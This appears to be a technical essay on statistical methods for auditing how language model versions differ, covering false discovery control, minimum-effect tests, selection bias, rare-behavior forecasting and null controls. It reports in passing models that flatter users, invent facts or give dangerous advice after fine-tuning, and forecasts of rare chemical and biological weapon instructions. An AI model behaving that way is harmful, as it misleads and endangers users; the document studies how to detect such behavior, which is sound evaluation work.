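Five of the methods use their own criteria for what counts as a pattern. Self-report asks the target model to describe its own behavior. Uniform probing spreads its queries evenly over fixed categories, and repeated-sample probing concentrates them on fewer categories. Adaptive red teaming bases each batch of unusual queries on the previous answers. The investigator agent does the same and keeps a log of everything it has seen. In the table, arrows show the change when the wrapper is added, and the methods in the last two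 rows have a built-in correction. The fixed-count search resembles DISCO, but its selector has access to the exact results and its bars are based on the largest possible number of hypotheses.

| Method | FDR, text | FDR, images | True discoveries per run, text | True discoveries per run, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 → 0.01 | 0.67 → 0.19 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 3.6 → 2.4 |
| Uniform probing | 0.70 → 0.02 | 0.67 → 0.07 | 1.3 → 0.3 | 2.0 → 1.3 |
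| Repeated-sample probing | 0.63 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.10 | 2.2 → 1.5 | 2.6 → 1.4 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.51 → 0.10 | 3.1 → 2.6 | 3.7 → 2.7 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 → 0.02 | 0.53 → 0.10 | 4.0 → 3.0 | 3.5 → 2.4 |
| Fixed-count search | 0.01 | 0.00 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 0.01 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

The investigator agent's uncorrected FDR on text is 0.27, below the paper's stated range of 0.4 to 0.95. Averages over all seven settings run from 0.38 to 0.82. On text, the two methods that adapted to earlier answers also had the lowest uncorrected FDRs. Looking at results before proposing the next hypothesis can evidently lead to better hypotheses, even though it complicates the statistics.

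With the wrapper, every method's false discovery rate (FDR) was well below the 10% target on text, but self-report's averaged 19% on images. On Handedness, four of the five corrected methods exceeded the target, with FDRs of 17% to 29%. Madras and colleagues suspect vague hypotheses, but labeling may also have contributed. Programs counted words and hedges in the text tasks and scored the patterns in Symmetry, while a model had to judge each image in Cats and Handedness, the two tasks where FDRs most clearly exceeded the target.

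DISCO made the most true discoveries on average among the methods with a guarantee, and more than any uncorrected search. Part of its lead over the five self-judging methods may be due to their instructions, which limited the length of their lists. They usually returned between seven and nine hypotheses, while DISCO reported about 12 on Hedging and 13 on Handedness. Against the fixed-count search, which is a fairer comparison, DISCO's advantage was still more than 60%. On Symmetry, DISCO made only about one true discovery per run, slightly fewer than the corrected investigator agent.

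Some hypotheses failed to replicate even when the estimated FDR was near zero. On Word Count with GPT-4o as the agent, DISCO reported 3.5 hypotheses per run and 3.1 replicated, so about 12% failed. The Storey estimate was zero because it doesn't count failures with p-values below 0.5.

Hiding the exact results from the selector didn't seem to hurt the search. The figures for DISCO combine the three-bin version with one that shows the selector exact e-values and model outputs, but whose guarantee can become much weaker. On text, the three-bin version made 8.9 true discoveries per run, compared with 5.3 for the version with exact results. On images, the two were nearly equal. Lowering the target from 10% to 2.5% also had little effect on text, where DISCO's true discoveries fell from 7.1 to 6.6.

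A simpler rule did almost as well. It reported each hypothesis as soon as its e-value passed 10, with no correction for the number of hypotheses. Its FDR was about 1% on both text and images, with 7.9 true discoveries per run on text and 5.9 on images. This rule limits the chance that any one false hypothesis passes, so it works when the agent proposes mostly true ones. In a simulation where real behaviors were rare, its FDR exceeded the target, while DISCO and the fixed-count search stayed below it.

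### Where the guarantee can fail

The guarantees require valid p-values, which require a verifier whose errors don't favor the hypothesis. If the labeling model mistakes ordinary politeness for flattery, each new round will inflate the e-value further. Freezing a hypothesis after three rounds limits this inflation but doesn't remove it. Replication may not reveal the problem, because the same models do the labeling again.

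The answers must also be independent. DISCO assumes that each answer depends only on its prompt, which is true of a fixed model but not of an assistant that remembers past conversations. The prompts are a greater concern, because a language model writes a whole batch in one call. Suppose the 30 prompts in a batch share themes, so that their verdicts have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, and a p-value calculated as 0.01 under independence should be about 0.12. With κ = 0.5, two such rounds would give an e-value of 25 if the correlation were ignored, when the correct value is about 2.

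Finally, the same agent model wrote the prompts for discovery and for replication. One verified finding was that an image model draws orange cats more often when the prompt describes a gentle cat than an angry one. If the agent tends to put gentle cats beside a warm fireplace, the fireplace could be causing the effect, and 100 more prompts from the same agent would reproduce it. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothesis may not hold beyond one way of generating prompts. A company could test whether its most important findings replicate on prompts from a different model or from real users.

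### Testing one hypothesis through its consequences

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses e-values to combine several tests of a single hypothesis. Its system, POPPER, is for scientific claims such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2". One agent proposes something that should be observable if the claim is true, and another tests it on existing data. The agents see only column names before they choose a test. POPPER multiplies the e-values, which it computes with κ = 0.5, and accepts the claim once the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 for an error rate of 10%.

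For ZAP70, the first test had a p-value of 1, which cut the total to 0.5. The second tested whether the gene's activity rises and falls with that of related genes. Its p-value of 0.0088 raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.78. The formula gives this total if the third test is counted as having a p-value of 1.

This works only if every test is relevant, meaning that its null hypothesis is true whenever the main null hypothesis is true. A language model checks this before each test. Without the check, the rate of false acceptances rose from 8% to 34% in one set of biology experiments. With it, the rates on three benchmarks were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%, although the paper's text says that all were below 10%. With Fisher's method instead of e-values, the rates were 17% to 31%. The choice of model also mattered a great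 deal. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false claims in one benchmark.

Claims about a model's behavior often fail the relevance requirement. In the earlier example, B softened its wording but referred fewer people to a professional, so softer wording is poor evidence that B is more cautious. An agent that multiplied e-values from several such tests could validate a claim that nobody would accept after reading the answers. Madras and colleagues avoided this method for that reason.

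POPPER also controls the error rate for one claim at a time, and Huang and colleagues leave FDR control to future work. Its totals are valid e-values, so a company could in principle apply e-BH to them. But it would have to continue testing after a total reaches 10, because if only one of 20 hypotheses is to pass at a 10% target, that hypothesis needs an e-value of 200.

### Decisions that can't wait

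Some searches continue indefinitely, so e-BH can't be applied at the end. For example, a company that tests a few hypotheses about every weekly release must decide whether to act on each result before the next one arrives. *PAPRIKA* (2020) defines this as the problem of online FDR control.

Most methods for this give the tester a budget for errors. In alpha-investing, described in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015), the tester starts with a small budget, called "wealth". Every test uses some of it, and every discovery adds more. Suppose, in a simplified version, that the wealth starts at 0.05, each test uses 0.005, and each discovery adds 0.05. Ten tests in a row without a discovery would use up the wealth, but one discovery would add enough for ten more tests. The 2015 paper introduced a method called LORD that controls the FDR in this setting. *SAFFRON* (2018) improved on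 LORD by estimating how much of the wealth goes to testing false hypotheses. As *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains, SAFFRON deducts nothing for a test whose p-value is below a cutoff, so it helps most when many hypotheses are true and their effects are strong.

The order of the tests matters, because a run of bad ideas early leaves less of the error budget for good ones later. The proofs that LORD and SAFFRON control the false discovery rate originally required independent p-values, but an agent that tests "B hedges more" and then "B qualifies its claims" on the same answers gets dependent ones. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extended the guarantee to positive dependence between tests that are close together in the sequence, which better describes an agent's paraphrases.

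An auditor with a fixed budget and a single report to write gains nothing from deciding on hypotheses before testing ends. A hypothesis with an e-value of 70 may fall short when it is the only strong result, but pass at the end because two others also have high e-values.

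## Differences too small to matter

Every hypothesis on a corrected list can be true and still describe a difference that nobody would notice. Suppose a verifier that never declares a tie picks B as the heavier user of commas in 52% of 10,000 independent pairs. The standard error of that share is 0.5 ÷ √10,000, or half a percentage point, so

z = (0.52 − 0.50) ÷ 0.005 = 4.

The p-value is about 0.00003, small enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 200 hypotheses. With 500 pairs, the same 52% would give a z of only 0.9 and a p-value of 0.19, even though B's use of commas is the same in both cases.

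Retraining a model probably changes most of its behaviors at least a little. Given enough outputs, almost any hypothesis that names the right model as showing a behavior more will therefore pass, and a describer guessing at random would name the right model half the time. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Lakens's online statistics textbook, describes a similar problem in the social sciences. Small, uninteresting correlations are so common there that researchers call them the "crud factor", and a test against exactly zero will usually detect them in a large dataset.

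### How to read an AUC of 0.57

In the audit by Pope and colleagues, the weakest hypotheses about the Harry Potter model that passed validation had AUCs of about 0.57. If the verifier scores one random answer from each model, the original model's answer gets the higher score about 57% of the time.

An AUC of 0.57 can describe two very different situations. Every answer may have changed slightly, in which case someone using the verifier's score to guess which model wrote a single answer would be right about 55% of the time. Or most answers may be indistinguishable while a few have changed blatantly. If the verifier recognizes all the changed answers and can't tell the rest apart, then

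AUC = ½ + ½ × share of answers changed,

so 0.57 would mean a blatant change in 14% of answers. The table gives both readings for several of the paper's AUCs. The first assumes that each model's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread.

| AUC | Where it occurred | Slight change everywhere: correct guesses | Blatant change in some answers: share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | Harry Potter model, weakest to pass | 55% | 14% |
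| 0.644 | Harry Potter model, strongest | 60% | 29% |
| 0.74 | Distilled model, average on Persona | 68% | 48% |
| 0.94 | Planted personas, average | 86% | 88% |

Pope and colleagues call the effect on the Harry Potter model mild because no AUC exceeded 0.644. That description is right if every answer became slightly vaguer. But some of their hypotheses describe answers left blank, and a model that left 29% of its answers blank would have a serious fault. It is impossible to distinguish these cases from the AUC alone, but a program that counts blank answers could do so.

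A pass doesn't show that an AUC is large either, because the AUC needed to pass falls as the verifier scores more answers. With 10,000 answers, an AUC of 0.52 would have passed even as the only discovery in a batch of 135.

### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues measured the size of a difference with two numbers to avoid confusing rare behaviors with weak ones. They used these numbers to compare two methods of writing hypotheses. Both methods started from two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

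The first method relies on language models throughout.

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt.
2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder and clusters the differences by embedding, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" fall into the same cluster.
3. Gemini summarizes each cluster as a hypothesis.
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the differences named. It discards the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

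The second method uses a sparse autoencoder. Llama 3.3 70B processes each prompt and answer, and the autoencoder records which features are active. Gemini then turns the features whose frequency differs most between the two models into 40 hypotheses.

Gemini was also the verifier on 500 held-out pairs, and was not shown which model a hypothesis named. For each pair, it picked one of the two models or neither. Frequency, as before, is the share of pairs in which it picked a model, and accuracy is the share of those picks that matched the hypothesis.

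The instructions allowed "neither" for a close call only after four tie-breaking rules failed to settle it. A frequency of 80% therefore doesn't mean that a reader would notice the difference in 80% of pairs.

The two methods did about equally well. On the two models with deliberately trained behaviors, both averaged over 87% accuracy. On the two Gemini releases, which differed less, the first method averaged 63% and the autoencoder 72%. The methods differed most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses were, which three language models rated from 1 to 5. The first method averaged 3.8 to 4.3 and the autoencoder 2.4 to 3.5. For example, the first method reported that the newer Gemini release "uses tables", while the autoencoder reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

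### Why one combined score misleads

Earlier work, including *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked hypotheses by a single difference in frequency. With Kempf and colleagues' verdicts, the equivalent is

combined score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A hypothesis with a frequency of 4% and an accuracy of 100% scores 0.04 × 1 = 0.04. One with a frequency of 100% and an accuracy of 52% also scores 1 × 0.04 = 0.04. The first describes something that only one model does, in one pair out of 25. For the second, the verifier gives a verdict on every pair but picks the wrong model almost half the time. The evidence for the first is also much stronger. On 500 pairs, it has 20 verdicts out of 20 in its favor, with a p-value of about one in a million, while the second has 260 out of 500, with a p-value of about 0.2.

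The next table shows how the combined score affects five of the first method's hypotheses. The last column is three language models' average rating, from 1 to 5, of how interesting each hypothesis would be if true.

| Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on risky financial advice gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 | 1.7 |
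| Newer Gemini uses more headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Financial model invents facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| Newer Gemini uses more tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| Financial model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 | 2.7 |

The combined score ranks the finding about harmful advice last, although a developer would most need to see that one. All 17 verdicts supported it, and a fair coin would give that result about once in 130,000 tries. The 100% accuracy is still a rough estimate because, with only 17 pairs, the data are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%.

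Frequency also depends on how broadly the describer words the behavior. The autoencoder method described the same model's advice as counter-intuitive, potentially harmful or contrary to common best practices. That hypothesis had a frequency of 17.2%, five times as high, and an accuracy of 96.5%.

The combined score is useful for checking the verifier's verdicts against direct counts. For tables in the two Gemini releases, the score gives a net difference of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 13.2 from the count of table markup, so the verifier was reasonably accurate here, though slightly low. The difference is real and well measured, but the raters found it completely uninteresting.

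### A behavior that both methods missed

Neither method detected that one model had been trained to assume its user is a woman. Both instead reported that the model gave shorter, less detailed answers, which was a real side effect of the training. The first method's version of this hypothesis had an accuracy of 97.3% and a frequency of 83%.

Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the altered model does assume the user is female when asked, for instance, what to wear to a wedding. They then had a language model rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to reveal this assumption, and only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. They sampled 200 answers from each model to each of these 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% of answers assumed a female user, and the original model did so slightly more often than the altered one. A larger test on 513 suitable prompts found no significant difference either.

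The verifier also classified this behavior inconsistently. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the verifier classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

A behavior with a frequency near zero on WildChat could still be common in a dating or clothing app that uses the same model, so anyone who quotes a frequency should say which prompts it was measured on.

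### Testing against a minimum

The company can avoid trivial findings by testing whether a difference exceeds a chosen minimum, instead of whether it exceeds zero. Murphy and Myors (1999), in *Testing the hypothesis that treatments have negligible effects*, worked out such minimum-effect tests for psychologists. The calculation is the usual one with the minimum in place of zero:

z = (observed gap − minimum) ÷ standard error.

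Suppose the share of answers that warn users is 3 percentage points higher for B than for A, with a standard error of 1 point, and the company decided beforehand that only a gap above 5 points would matter.

| Null hypothesis | z | One-sided p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is zero or less | 3 | 0.001 | B warns more often |
| The gap is 5 points or less | −2 | 0.98 | Nothing suggests that the gap exceeds 5 points |
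| The gap is 5 points or more | −2 | 0.02 | The gap is below 5 points |

The last row is a one-sided equivalence test, which can provide evidence that a difference is too small to matter. Together, the three tests support the conclusion that B warns more often than A, but by less than the company cares about.

Small samples often support no conclusion. In an invented example from Lakens, people who have carried heavy boxes report a mood 0.32 points lower than people who have not, and researchers consider any difference under half a point negligible. With 15 people in each group, the researchers can't show that the difference is nonzero or that it is negligible, but they can show both with 200 in each group and the same averages.

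A minimum-effect test needs more data than a test against zero. If the true gap is 8 points, showing that it exceeds 5 takes (8 ÷ 3)², or about seven times, as many outputs as showing that it exceeds zero. If the minimum is well chosen, every gap that passes is both statistically and practically significant. The company can apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the new p-values as before, but a false discovery is now any reported gap whose true size is below the minimum. The minimum also leaves a margin for the verifier's unequal errors. If these errors could inflate the gap by up to 3 points, a measured rate gap of more than 5 points still implies a true gap of more than 2.

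Requiring the observed gap to exceed a minimum is a much weaker rule. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, a procedure that looks for properties of test questions that are associated with a model's errors. It confirms a property only if the error rates with and without it differ by at least 10 points on held-out questions. The paper notes that this doesn't show the true gap is that large. With 40 questions in each group and an error rate of about 40%, the standard error of the gap is 11 points. Two groups with identical true error rates would then differ by 10 points or more in the expected direction about 18% of the time.

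### Why significant effects shrink

If the company reports only hypotheses that pass, it will overstate their effects. A hypothesis is more likely to pass when chance has enlarged its measured effect, and the company then reports that enlarged effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The table shows it for a true gap of 3 points.

| Standard error | Threshold | Smallest gap that passes | Chance of passing | Average gap among passes |
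|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.05 | 3.3 points | 44% | 4.8 points |
| 2 points | 0.00025 | 7.0 points | 2% | 7.7 points |
| 1 point | 0.05 | 1.6 points | 91% | 3.2 points |
| 1 point | 0.00025 | 3.5 points | 32% | 4.1 points |

In the first two rows, the true gap is too small to pass unless chance makes the measured gap larger, so every reported figure is too high. The Bonferroni threshold for 200 hypotheses increases the exaggeration because the measured gap must be even larger to pass. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* reports the same pattern in brain imaging, where stricter corrections reduce false positives but inflate the reported size of the remaining effects.

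A significant result from a small, noisy study is more likely to be a large overestimate. People often conclude instead that the effect must be strong because it reached significance in such a study. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes this reasoning as a fallacy.

Repantis and colleagues examined Claude Haiku 4.5's errors on LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long texts. On the discovery half, 20 of 34 properties had error-rate gaps of at least 10 points, but only one of the 20 passed an uncorrected test. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on inputs with a high density of entity phrases, such as names. That gap shrank to 5 points on the held-out half. In a controlled test with a built-in difficulty, the average gap for six properties fell only from 46 to 34 points, as expected when the underlying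 effects are large.

Held-out data removes the exaggeration that comes from choosing hypotheses on the discovery set. But when the company reports only the hypotheses that passed on the held-out set, it selects again, and the held-out estimates for those hypotheses are too high.

### Fresh samples and adjusted intervals

The simplest remedy is to test the reported hypotheses on a third set of prompts and publish all the new estimates. Luck in the held-out set can't affect these estimates, so they are not inflated, but publishing only the largest would inflate the results again. The company should also run any minimum-effect test on this third set, unless it planned that test for every hypothesis in the original batch.

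If no more outputs are available, the company can adjust the interval for the selection. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that somebody chose the hypothesis before seeing its result. As *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains, it contains the true value less than 95% of the time when the hypothesis was chosen for having the largest result. A conditional interval instead contains the true gaps that would make the observed gap plausible among results that pass.

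Suppose the standard error is 2 points and the company reports gaps above 3.3 points. For an observed gap of 8 points, the ordinary interval is 4.1 to 11.9 points and the conditional interval is almost the same, at 3.6 to 11.9. For an observed gap of 4 points, which barely passed, the ordinary interval is 0.1 to 7.9, but the conditional interval is about −17 to 7.4, so the data provide almost no information about the size of the effect, or even its direction. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) notes that such intervals can be infinitely long when the winner has close competitors.

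Other methods give narrower intervals with a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over everything the company might have selected. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) compares several such methods. The simplest is to widen all 200 intervals from 2 to 3.7 standard errors on each side, so that at least 95% of the time all 200 contain their true values at once. The interval for whichever hypothesis the company picks then also contains its true value at least 95% of the time.

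Whether to correct an estimate for selection depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes choosing the best option from estimating how good the chosen option is. A company that must release one of five fixes for sycophancy can often take the one with the best result. If it also promises customers that flattery will fall by 12 points, it needs an estimate that corrects for having picked the best of five results.

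### Rare behaviors and sample size

A minimum difference of 5 percentage points would exclude every behavior that occurs in fewer than 5% of answers, including some that could kill people. If B recommends a fatal dose in one answer out of 10,000, and the company serves a million such answers a day, about 100 users a day will receive that recommendation.

The company would probably not see this in testing. The chance that a behavior with rate p appears at least once in n independent outputs is

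1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A behavior that occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs has a 5% chance of appearing at least once in 500 outputs, and it takes about 30,000 outputs to raise that chance to 95%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple rule to surgeons based on the same calculation: if there are no events in n cases, the upper 95% limit on the rate is 3/n. After 500 outputs without the behavior, the upper limit is therefore 0.6%, or one in 167.

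That limit is not an estimate of the rate. Suppose A produced no fatal doses in 300,000 outputs and B none in 3,000. The upper limits are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, but this doesn't show that B is 100 times as dangerous. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using upper limits in further calculations to be conservative can backfire. They recommend combining the data with what people already know, which here might include the rates in earlier versions.

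The 30,000 outputs also have to be independent. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always triggers the behavior and the rest never do. Ten outputs from each of 3,000 prompts would total 30,000, but the chance that any of those prompts triggers the behavior is only 26%.

Seeing a behavior once is much easier than showing that it has become more common. If the rate doubled from 1 in 10,000 in version A to 2 in 10,000 in version B, a test at the 0.05 level would need about 185,000 outputs from each version for 80% power. People would also have to read the flagged answers, since most would be false alarms. Small differences are hard to confirm for more common behaviors too. In simulations with 55 to 80 questions in each half, JANUS confirmed a true gap of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. Repantis and colleagues therefore don't treat their empty lists on public benchmarks as evidence that no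 such gaps exist.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

More information per prompt can partly replace more prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each prompt elicits a behavior, even if that probability is far below 1%. Over n prompts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

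With 10,000 prompts that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, this is 63%.

The prompts with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk, and a small sample may not include them, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts needed to find one with a score that high. They then extend the line to estimate the highest score among 90,000 prompts.

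They tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

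A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts were sampled. The method also assumes that test prompts resemble the ones users will send. Still, the method is more informative than 900 clean answers, which would only put an upper bound of about 1 in 300 on the average rate.

### Setting the threshold

The right minimum depends on how severe each case is and on how many people will be exposed to it, as well as on its frequency. The company can start from the number of extra cases it is prepared to accept:

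minimum difference = acceptable extra cases per day ÷ relevant prompts per day.

Suppose 20,000 users a day describe a symptom. If the company would accept 2,000 more answers a day with a needless warning, the minimum difference that matters for that hypothesis is 10 percentage points. If it would accept only ten more answers a day that discourage someone from seeing a doctor, the minimum for that hypothesis is 0.05 points. A single minimum for all 200 hypotheses would be far too strict for needless warnings or far too lax for answers that discourage seeing a doctor.

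Testing the stricter minimum requires a large sample. If 0.1% of A's answers discourage users from seeing a doctor and B is no worse, the company needs about 49,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 0.05 percentage points, even with a perfect verifier. If it can't collect and check that many, it should report that it could not rule out an increase that matters.

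For some harms, even one case is unacceptable. Jones and colleagues note that a single failure can be catastrophic when the risk is high-stakes. Usable instructions for a chemical weapon are an example. One confirmed case is then reason enough to act, even if B has not been shown to fail this way more often than A.

Language models should not choose the smallest difference that matters. In Kempf and colleagues' ratings, harmful advice scored 2.7 out of 5 for interest, lower than inventing facts, while the autoencoder's broader description of the same advice scored 4.3. The raters were instructed to reward novelty as well as impact, so a dangerous but familiar behavior could score low.

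Doctors are better placed to judge how much harm bad medical advice does, and the company's usage records show how many people ask for medical advice. Deciding how many cases are acceptable means deciding how much risk other people face. A developer that decides this alone has an incentive to set the smallest difference that matters too high, because it then has fewer problems to report. Where users would bear the harm, an independent auditor or a regulator should approve that minimum.

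They should do so before anyone opens the held-out set, or the company could pick a minimum just above the worst result. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, a review of minimum-effect tests in psychology, observes that their usefulness depends largely on how researchers justify the minimum. The company should therefore publish its reasons. It should also publish the estimate and interval for every hypothesis it tested, so that a hospital with a lower tolerance for bad advice can apply its own minimum.

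## Checking the whole procedure against known answers

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the false discovery rate only if the p-values are valid, and a mistake anywhere earlier in the procedure can make them invalid. For example, a bug might make the company's program show A's answer first in every pair, and the verifier might pick the first of two equally good answers 56% of the time. With 500 pairs and no ties, a typical hypothesis of the form "A does this more" will then have a p-value of about 0.004, even if the versions are identical. If 100 of the 200 hypotheses have this form, about 70 of them will pass the correction at 5%.

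To find such faults, the company can run the whole procedure, from sampling the answers to printing the list, on data where it already knows the correct result.

### Comparing a model with itself

In the simplest check, a null control, version A answers all 1,000 prompts twice, the program labels the second set of answers "B", and everything else runs as usual. The describer will still write hypotheses, but any that pass are false discoveries because both sets of answers come from the same model.

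The model must answer with its normal randomness. Without it, the two sets would be nearly identical and almost every comparison would be a tie. The second set must also go through the same steps as B's real answers. If the company collected B's answers through a different interface, it should use that interface here too, or the control won't show any difference the interface makes.

The table shows what to expect from ten such runs with 200 hypotheses each, if the procedure works and the hypotheses are independent.

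| Rule | Findings in ten runs | Runs with at least one finding |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, threshold of 0.05 | 100 | 10 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% | about 0.55 | 0.5 |

With either correction, a finding in one of the ten runs is unremarkable, and findings in exactly two would happen about 7% of the time. Findings in three or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so if the company sees that many, it should look for a fault before reporting anything about the real versions.

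Ten runs without a finding are weak evidence of a low error rate. A procedure that wrongly reported something in 26% of runs would produce ten clean runs 5% of the time, and by the same standard, ruling out an error rate of 10% takes 29 clean runs. The uncorrected results are more informative because they use all 2,000 p-values. About 5% of these should be 0.05 or less, about 10% should be 0.10 or less, and so on.

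Suppose 130 hypotheses pass the uncorrected threshold instead of the expected 100. If the hypotheses were independent, the standard deviation of the count would be about 10, and 130 would be strong evidence of a fault. But hypotheses about the same answers overlap, and an average correlation of only 0.02 between their passes would raise the standard deviation to about 22, making 130 fairly ordinary. A count of 300 would still indicate a fault.

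The pattern of the extra findings helps locate the cause. If the first set is named in nearly all of them, the order of the answers or a visible label is probably responsible. If both sets are named equally often and the findings disappear on newly sampled answers, the program may be testing hypotheses on the same answers that the describer read. All ten runs would cost about $180 at the nine cents per hypothesis that Pope and colleagues spent.

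In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this control on "diffing agents", which write their own prompts to look for differences between two models. An agent has ten turns, can request up to five answers at a time from each model, and then reports a difference or none. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical unless the evidence is significant at the 5% level, but it judges significance itself, without a separate statistical test. The team describes the false positive rate on identical models as generally low and expects that using a separate agent for validation would lower it substantially.

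A same-model run can't reveal whether a verifier makes more errors on one model's answers than on the other's, because both sets come from A. It can also miss the mistake of treating ten pairs of answers to one prompt as independent. In a real comparison, B may hedge more than A about chest pain and less about taxes, so pairs from the same prompt resemble one another. When both answers come from A, neither set tends to hedge more on any prompt, so the ten pairs are independent and the faulty test gives correct p-values.

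### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling the labels on real answers from A and B can expose that error. For each prompt, the program swaps the labels on all ten pairs with probability one half, and then the whole procedure runs on the relabeled data. Any finding is now due to chance, but the ten pairs still resemble one another. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3 and the test ignores it, about 20% of hypotheses will pass at the 0.05 level. Over ten runs, that is about 390 findings instead of 100. Deciding separately for each pair whether to swap its labels would remove the correlation and hide the error.

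The company also has to shuffle the labels before the describer reads anything. Suppose the program mistakenly tests hypotheses on the discovery set. If the company shuffles after the describer has finished, the new labels will be unrelated to the ones the describer saw, so the p-values will look correct despite the mistake.

*Measured or Real?* (2026), a study of measurements that models produce, used this kind of shuffle to check a method for comparing models on benchmarks. For each test question, it randomly reassigned the models' scores to model names, keeping each model's scores together, so that no real gap remained between any two models. Over 200 shuffles of each of four benchmarks, the method wrongly found at least one gap in 5.0% to 7.0% of shuffles, compared with an intended 5%. No single benchmark's rate is clearly too high. The total was 49 errors in 800 shuffles, against an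 expected 40, and chance would produce an excess that large about 9% of the time.

Shuffled data can also help estimate what fraction of the hypotheses on a real list are false. Repantis and colleagues divide the average number of properties that exceed a threshold under shuffled labels by the number that exceed it under the real labels. If 40 hypotheses pass with the real labels and an average of six pass with shuffled labels, the estimate is 15%. Overlap between hypotheses doesn't change the average count at a fixed threshold. However, Repantis and colleagues use the data to choose the threshold, so they describe their procedure as a screen that does not guarantee any particular false discovery rate.

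Shuffling doesn't reveal whether a verifier makes more errors on one model's answers than on the other's, either. Each relabeled group contains about as many of B's answers as of A's, so a verifier that wrongly flags B's longer answers will flag both groups about equally often.

### Choosing the right comparison

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They used a standard analysis of the time without correcting for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model. A copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing, processed 300 movie-review sentences. Some of its internal activity still correlated significantly with whether a review was positive.

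A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations, but the paper also found a harder problem. It trained simple classifiers to recognize positive reviews from the internal activity of the trained BERT, and did the same for 100 random copies. On 1,000 sentences, the classifiers for every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those for the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information is already in the words, and some of it remains in a random network.

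The company can make the same mistake by comparing its results only with chance. Suppose it wants to claim that new safety data made B more cautious. Retraining A on the old data would also change the model a little, and a test with enough prompts would detect some of those changes, so a better control is A retrained on only the old data. If 30 of 200 hypotheses pass for B and 25 pass for this control, the safety data may have caused very few of the changes.

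### Why rejecting nonsense is not enough

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper from October, examines "acceptance guards", the tests that automated research systems use to decide which of their proposals to accept. It distinguishes a descriptive test, which checks a proposal's defining property, from a consequence test, which checks something that should follow if the proposal means what people think it means. The paper measures three rates:

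- the null acceptance rate, the share of empty or deliberately broken proposals that the descriptive test accepts;
- the positive acceptance rate, the share of genuine proposals that it accepts;
- the consequence agreement rate, the share of accepted proposals that the consequence test supports.

One experiment used two tests to check simplified descriptions of physical systems. The descriptive test checks whether the simplified variables predict their own future. A description that replaces every state with zero contains no information about the system, but it predicts its own future perfectly, and it passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. The second test, which checks whether the description preserves chosen measurements of the original system, rejected it every time. On 24 constructed systems with known answers, the descriptive test alone accepted 47 of 72 null descriptions. The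 two tests together accepted none of the null descriptions and all 24 correct ones.

A hypothesis about a model can be similarly empty. The claim "More than 20% of B's answers respond to the user's question" would pass a threshold test for any working assistant. Null controls are necessary because they show when a test accepts such claims.

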